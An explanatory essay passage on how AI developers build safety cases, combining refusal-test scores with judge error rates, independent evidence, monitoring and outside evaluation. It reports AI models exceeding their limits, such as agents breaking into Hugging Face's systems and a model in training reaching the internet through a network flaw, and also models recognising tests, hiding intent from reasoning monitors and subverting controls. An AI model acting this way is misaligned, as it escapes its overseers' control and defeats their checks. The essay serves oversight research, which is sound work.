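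The absence of any stated intent to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the model is behaving well. The evidence is stronger when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing down the steps, because a harmful plan would then probably have to appear in the text. It becomes weaker as models learn to do more without writing down the steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports reduced monitorability, meaning that misbehaviour has become harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

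## Combining test scores with other evidence in a safety claim

Developers never have conclusive evidence that a model is safe when they decide whether to release it. A result such as "the model refused 1,000 of 1,000 harmful requests" only describes what happened in one test. To base a decision on that result, someone has to explain what it is supposed to show, why it shows it, and what would change their mind.

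### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries write this explanation down and call it a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A simple one might concern a railway bridge:

- **Claim:** Trains can cross the bridge safely at 100 km/h.
- **Evidence:** A test train crossed it 50 times at that speed, and the bridge bent no more than its designers had calculated.
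- **Argument:** The test train was heavier than any train in service, so lighter trains will strain the bridge less.
- **Doubts:** The steel may rust, or wind may add to the load.

Engineers call these doubts defeaters. A defeater can undermine the claim even if all the evidence is accurate, so a good safety case lists the known defeaters and a response to each, such as a yearly inspection for rust.

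Safety cases became prominent in Britain after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation to the regulator, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. The operator, which knew the installation best, now had to explain why it was safe, not just follow a list of rules.

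*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same principle to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so a developer may need a safety case long before release. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds in 2024:

1. The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. Control measures, such as monitoring, would stop it.
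3. It could cause one despite those measures, but it can be trusted not to.
4. AI advisers that have earned our trust judge it to be safe.

In January 2025, researchers from Britain's AI safety institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Redwood Research sketched a case of the second kind, for an agent that works inside an AI company and must not leak the company's secrets. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, builds models that try to leak data past the safeguards. The case then depends on three claims that the test score does not establish. The red team has to be at least as good at leaking data as the real agent, the safeguards have to work as well in real use as in the test, and the developer has to extrapolate cautiously from the test to real use.

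### Rewriting a refusal score

Suppose that the 1,000 harmful requests all sought help with phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords and the like. The developer wants to turn the score into a claim that others can check. With invented numbers, the work might go like this:

1. **Source of the requests.** The developer drew them at random from phishing requests that people had sent in English to its previous model between March and May. The claim can cover only requests like these.
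2. **Exposure during training.** The training data contains close copies of 60 requests. The developer drops them, which leaves 940. The search may have missed reworded copies.
3. **Signs of evaluation awareness.** In 40 of the remaining cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Dropping these leaves 900. The model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it.
4. **The judge's error rate.** Another model judged the answers. When researchers gave it 200 answers that people had found harmful, it missed 20. Its true miss rate could be as high as 15%.
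5. **Upper bound on failure.** The zero-failure bound for 900 requests is 0.41%. But a judge that misses 15% of harmful answers catches only 85% of failures, so the developer divides by 0.85 and gets 0.48%. (Both limits are at the 97.5% level, so that together they hold with at least 95% confidence.)
6. **Adversarial testing.** Four specialists spent 300 hours trying to get round the refusals and found two wordings that worked. The claim therefore can't cover people who set out to do this.
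7. **Limits on use.** Every test was a single request in an ordinary chat, so the claim doesn't cover long conversations or agents.
8. **Grounds for withdrawal.** After release, reviewers will read 2,000 random answers to phishing requests each month. If more than 15 are harmful, the developer will withdraw the claim. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, a given month would exceed that limit less than 5% of the time.

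The rewritten claim is much longer than the original:

> When someone asks for help with phishing in a single English chat message, this model gives a harmful answer less than once in 200 requests (95% confidence, allowing for the judge's errors). This applies to requests like those people sent to the previous model from March to May. It does not cover agents, long conversations or deliberate attempts to get round refusals. Specialists found two working methods of getting round refusals in 300 hours. The model may have identified more of the test requests as tests than its output showed, and its training data may have included reworded copies of the requests. The developer will withdraw the claim if reviewers find more than 15 harmful answers in a monthly sample of 2,000.

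This is less impressive than 1,000 out of 1,000, but a reader can see what to worry about. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of one in 200, someone who sends 100 such requests has about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Developers of safety tests often don't state the limits on how the tests should be used. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that the paper introducing TrustLLM discusses its shortcomings at length but gives no general warning that results for a chat model may not hold for agents built on it.

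Even the long version of the claim covers only how often the model gives a certain kind of answer. A safety claim also needs evidence about harm that the refusal test does not provide, such as how much a phishing email written by the model adds to what criminals can already do, and how quickly the developer closes the accounts of people who keep asking for one.

### When a second kind of evidence helps

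A second test would strengthen the developer's claim only if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose that before any testing there is a 50% chance that the model never helps with phishing and a 50% chance that it helps 1% of the time. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the judge is broken and accepts every answer.

The model then passes 1,000 tests. If the judge works, a model that helps 1% of the time would almost certainly have failed at least once. Nearly all the remaining doubt is therefore about the judge, and the chance that the model is unsafe is (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 4.8%. A second clean run of 1,000 tests has very different effects depending on who judges it:

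| Judge of the second run | Remaining chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No second run | 4.8% |
| The same judge | 4.8% |
| Another judge, broken in half of the cases where the first is | 2.4% |
| Another judge, whose faults are independent of the first's | 0.25% |

Running a thousand more tests with the same judge does not reduce the doubt in this case. Using an independent judge reduces it by a factor of about 19, but an independent judge is hard to find.

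In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that programs written separately can still tend to fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simple missile-defence problem, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on roughly 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, so different mistakes tended to cause failures on the same inputs.

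A developer therefore has to estimate how far two pieces of evidence depend on each other. Good results on past projects are only a modest guide, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, low dependence in earlier systems does not make low dependence almost certain in the next one. They also complain that people usually combine several kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

Later work tried to combine such evidence formally. Engineers call an argument with two separate lines of evidence, such as testing and proof, a two-legged argument. In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed an idealised two-legged argument for a safety system that acts only when called upon. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. But they found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its results are entirely favourable.

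Favourable test results can weaken a safety claim when they cast doubt on the method that produced them. If an evaluator expects even a good model to fail about once in 200 requests, 10,000 passes in a row are a sign that the judge scoring the responses isn't working. Any earlier results from the same judge also become suspect.

Dependence is a growing concern because AI models now produce much of the evidence about other AI models. They write test questions, judge answers, search for attacks and monitor agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If one family of models does all of these jobs, a mistake that it doesn't recognise could pass every check. For example, the GPT models that reviewed finished code accepted their own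 wrong programs more often than those written by other models.

Using another developer's model as the judge should help, though perhaps less than hoped, because developers train on much of the same text. Adding a check that can't share the fault is better. For example, an engineer can look at the server logs to see whether an agent sent any data out, regardless of how the judge scored its transcript.

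### Evidence from use

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. These users provide inputs that no tester thought of. OpenAI paused internal use of its agent for long tasks because of failures that the usual tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access only after adding, among other things, monitoring of whole sequences of actions and more control for users.

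The zero-failure bound also limits what each stage can show. After a stage without failures, a next stage with ten times as many uses could still produce about 30 failures. Discovering failures this way may be acceptable for rude answers, but it is bad for failures that could kill people, because the developer learns of them only when they happen.

Early users may also differ from later ones. A company's own staff are unlikely to try to make the model write phishing emails for criminal use, so a month of internal use without incident is weak evidence about what criminals will get from it.

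Monitoring can shorten the time between a failure and the response. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Help Net Security reports that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the work uses.

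An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so this kind of monitoring mostly limits harm. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction, but a person or another system has to notice the problem first.

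Incident reports show what has already gone wrong. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A count like this doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how often the models ran without an incident. It also depends on how hard people looked, so a developer with no monitoring would have very few incidents to report. But one well-documented incident can refute a claim that something can't happen, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

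### How developers argued for safety in 2026

OpenAI now wants a safety argument before training as well as before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. It says the company is working towards full safety cases, but that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because new abilities emerge as models improve.

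The guidelines address several weaknesses of test scores. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds above which work on it can't proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer needs a separate argument for releasing the model.

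OpenAI also proposed that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

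Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI later confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Failed tests could settle this decision because OpenAI only had to establish that some of the failures were real and serious in order to justify a delay. Passed tests could not have settled it, since a release would have required OpenAI to argue that the tests resembled real use, that the model had not recognised them as tests, and that the judge had missed nothing important. A mistaken delay also does much less harm than a mistaken release, at least to the public.

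Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, including one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and writes a Risk Report that covers its models together. *All the lab's AI safety plans* records that by 2025 Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case about the risk from models with misaligned goals once models reached a certain level of ability. The case has to identify the main risks and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level.

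The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report show the value of writing the argument out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A reviewer who saw only a test score could not have made these two judgements separately.

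OpenAI's leaders' latest proposal, from around the start of December, would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the requirement. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, although outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures.

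### Letting outsiders check

A company that writes its own safety case chooses which evidence goes into it. An outsider who sees only the finished document can find gaps in the reasoning but can't tell what the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) faced this limit in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they based their review on the internal version of the report alone. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

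In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic began with METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and can use most of the systems that Anthropic's risk assessors use, but they can't see customer data or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

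OpenAI's first agreements, in November, were narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people have four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors under control. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

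- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This is a good set of claims because the evidence for the first comes from training data and the evidence for the third comes from actual work. But the claims are not independent. If the last one is false, a model could subvert its controls without leaving readable signs, and the clean results for the second and third would be much weaker evidence.

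Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi's more basic complaint is that none of the four groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

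Wider access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company's redactions to METR's assessment of its research speed make the assessment harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that METR was worried about. He may be right, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement and independence. The companies still choose their evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for them.

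### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The standard warning about safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, probably after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger.

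The Nimrod Review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. They relied on the aircraft's record instead of the analysis that was supposed to test that assumption.

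Nancy Leveson, who worked on the experiment with 27 programs, has argued that even careful people, when asked to show that a system is safe, tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers assume that the system is dangerous and search for ways it could cause an accident. An AI developer with a release date and a large investment at stake has at least as much reason to be biased as an aircraft manufacturer. Language models may make the paperwork worse, because they can write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in an afternoon.

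Defenders reply that these are reasons to write safety cases differently. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and have the people who run the system write them. He suggested the name "risk case" to keep attention on what could go wrong. A developer can also use Leveson's search for dangers to draw up the list of doubts in a safety case, and pay a separate team to look for doubts the writers missed.

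A developer that releases a model based on a test score also relies on an argument, with all the same assumptions about the requests, the judge and the users. It hasn't written them down, so nobody can check them. This seems to me a good reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't show that writing down assumptions prevents accidents, and there is little direct evidence about whether it does.

Whether a safety case is more than paperwork depends on whether it can stop a project. The Nimrod kept flying with its hazards unresolved. OpenAI's guidelines let a single senior manager veto a training run, which could prevent an AI model from going ahead in the same way. But those managers work for the company that wants to train the model, and if they raise no objections, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they had none or chose not to raise them.
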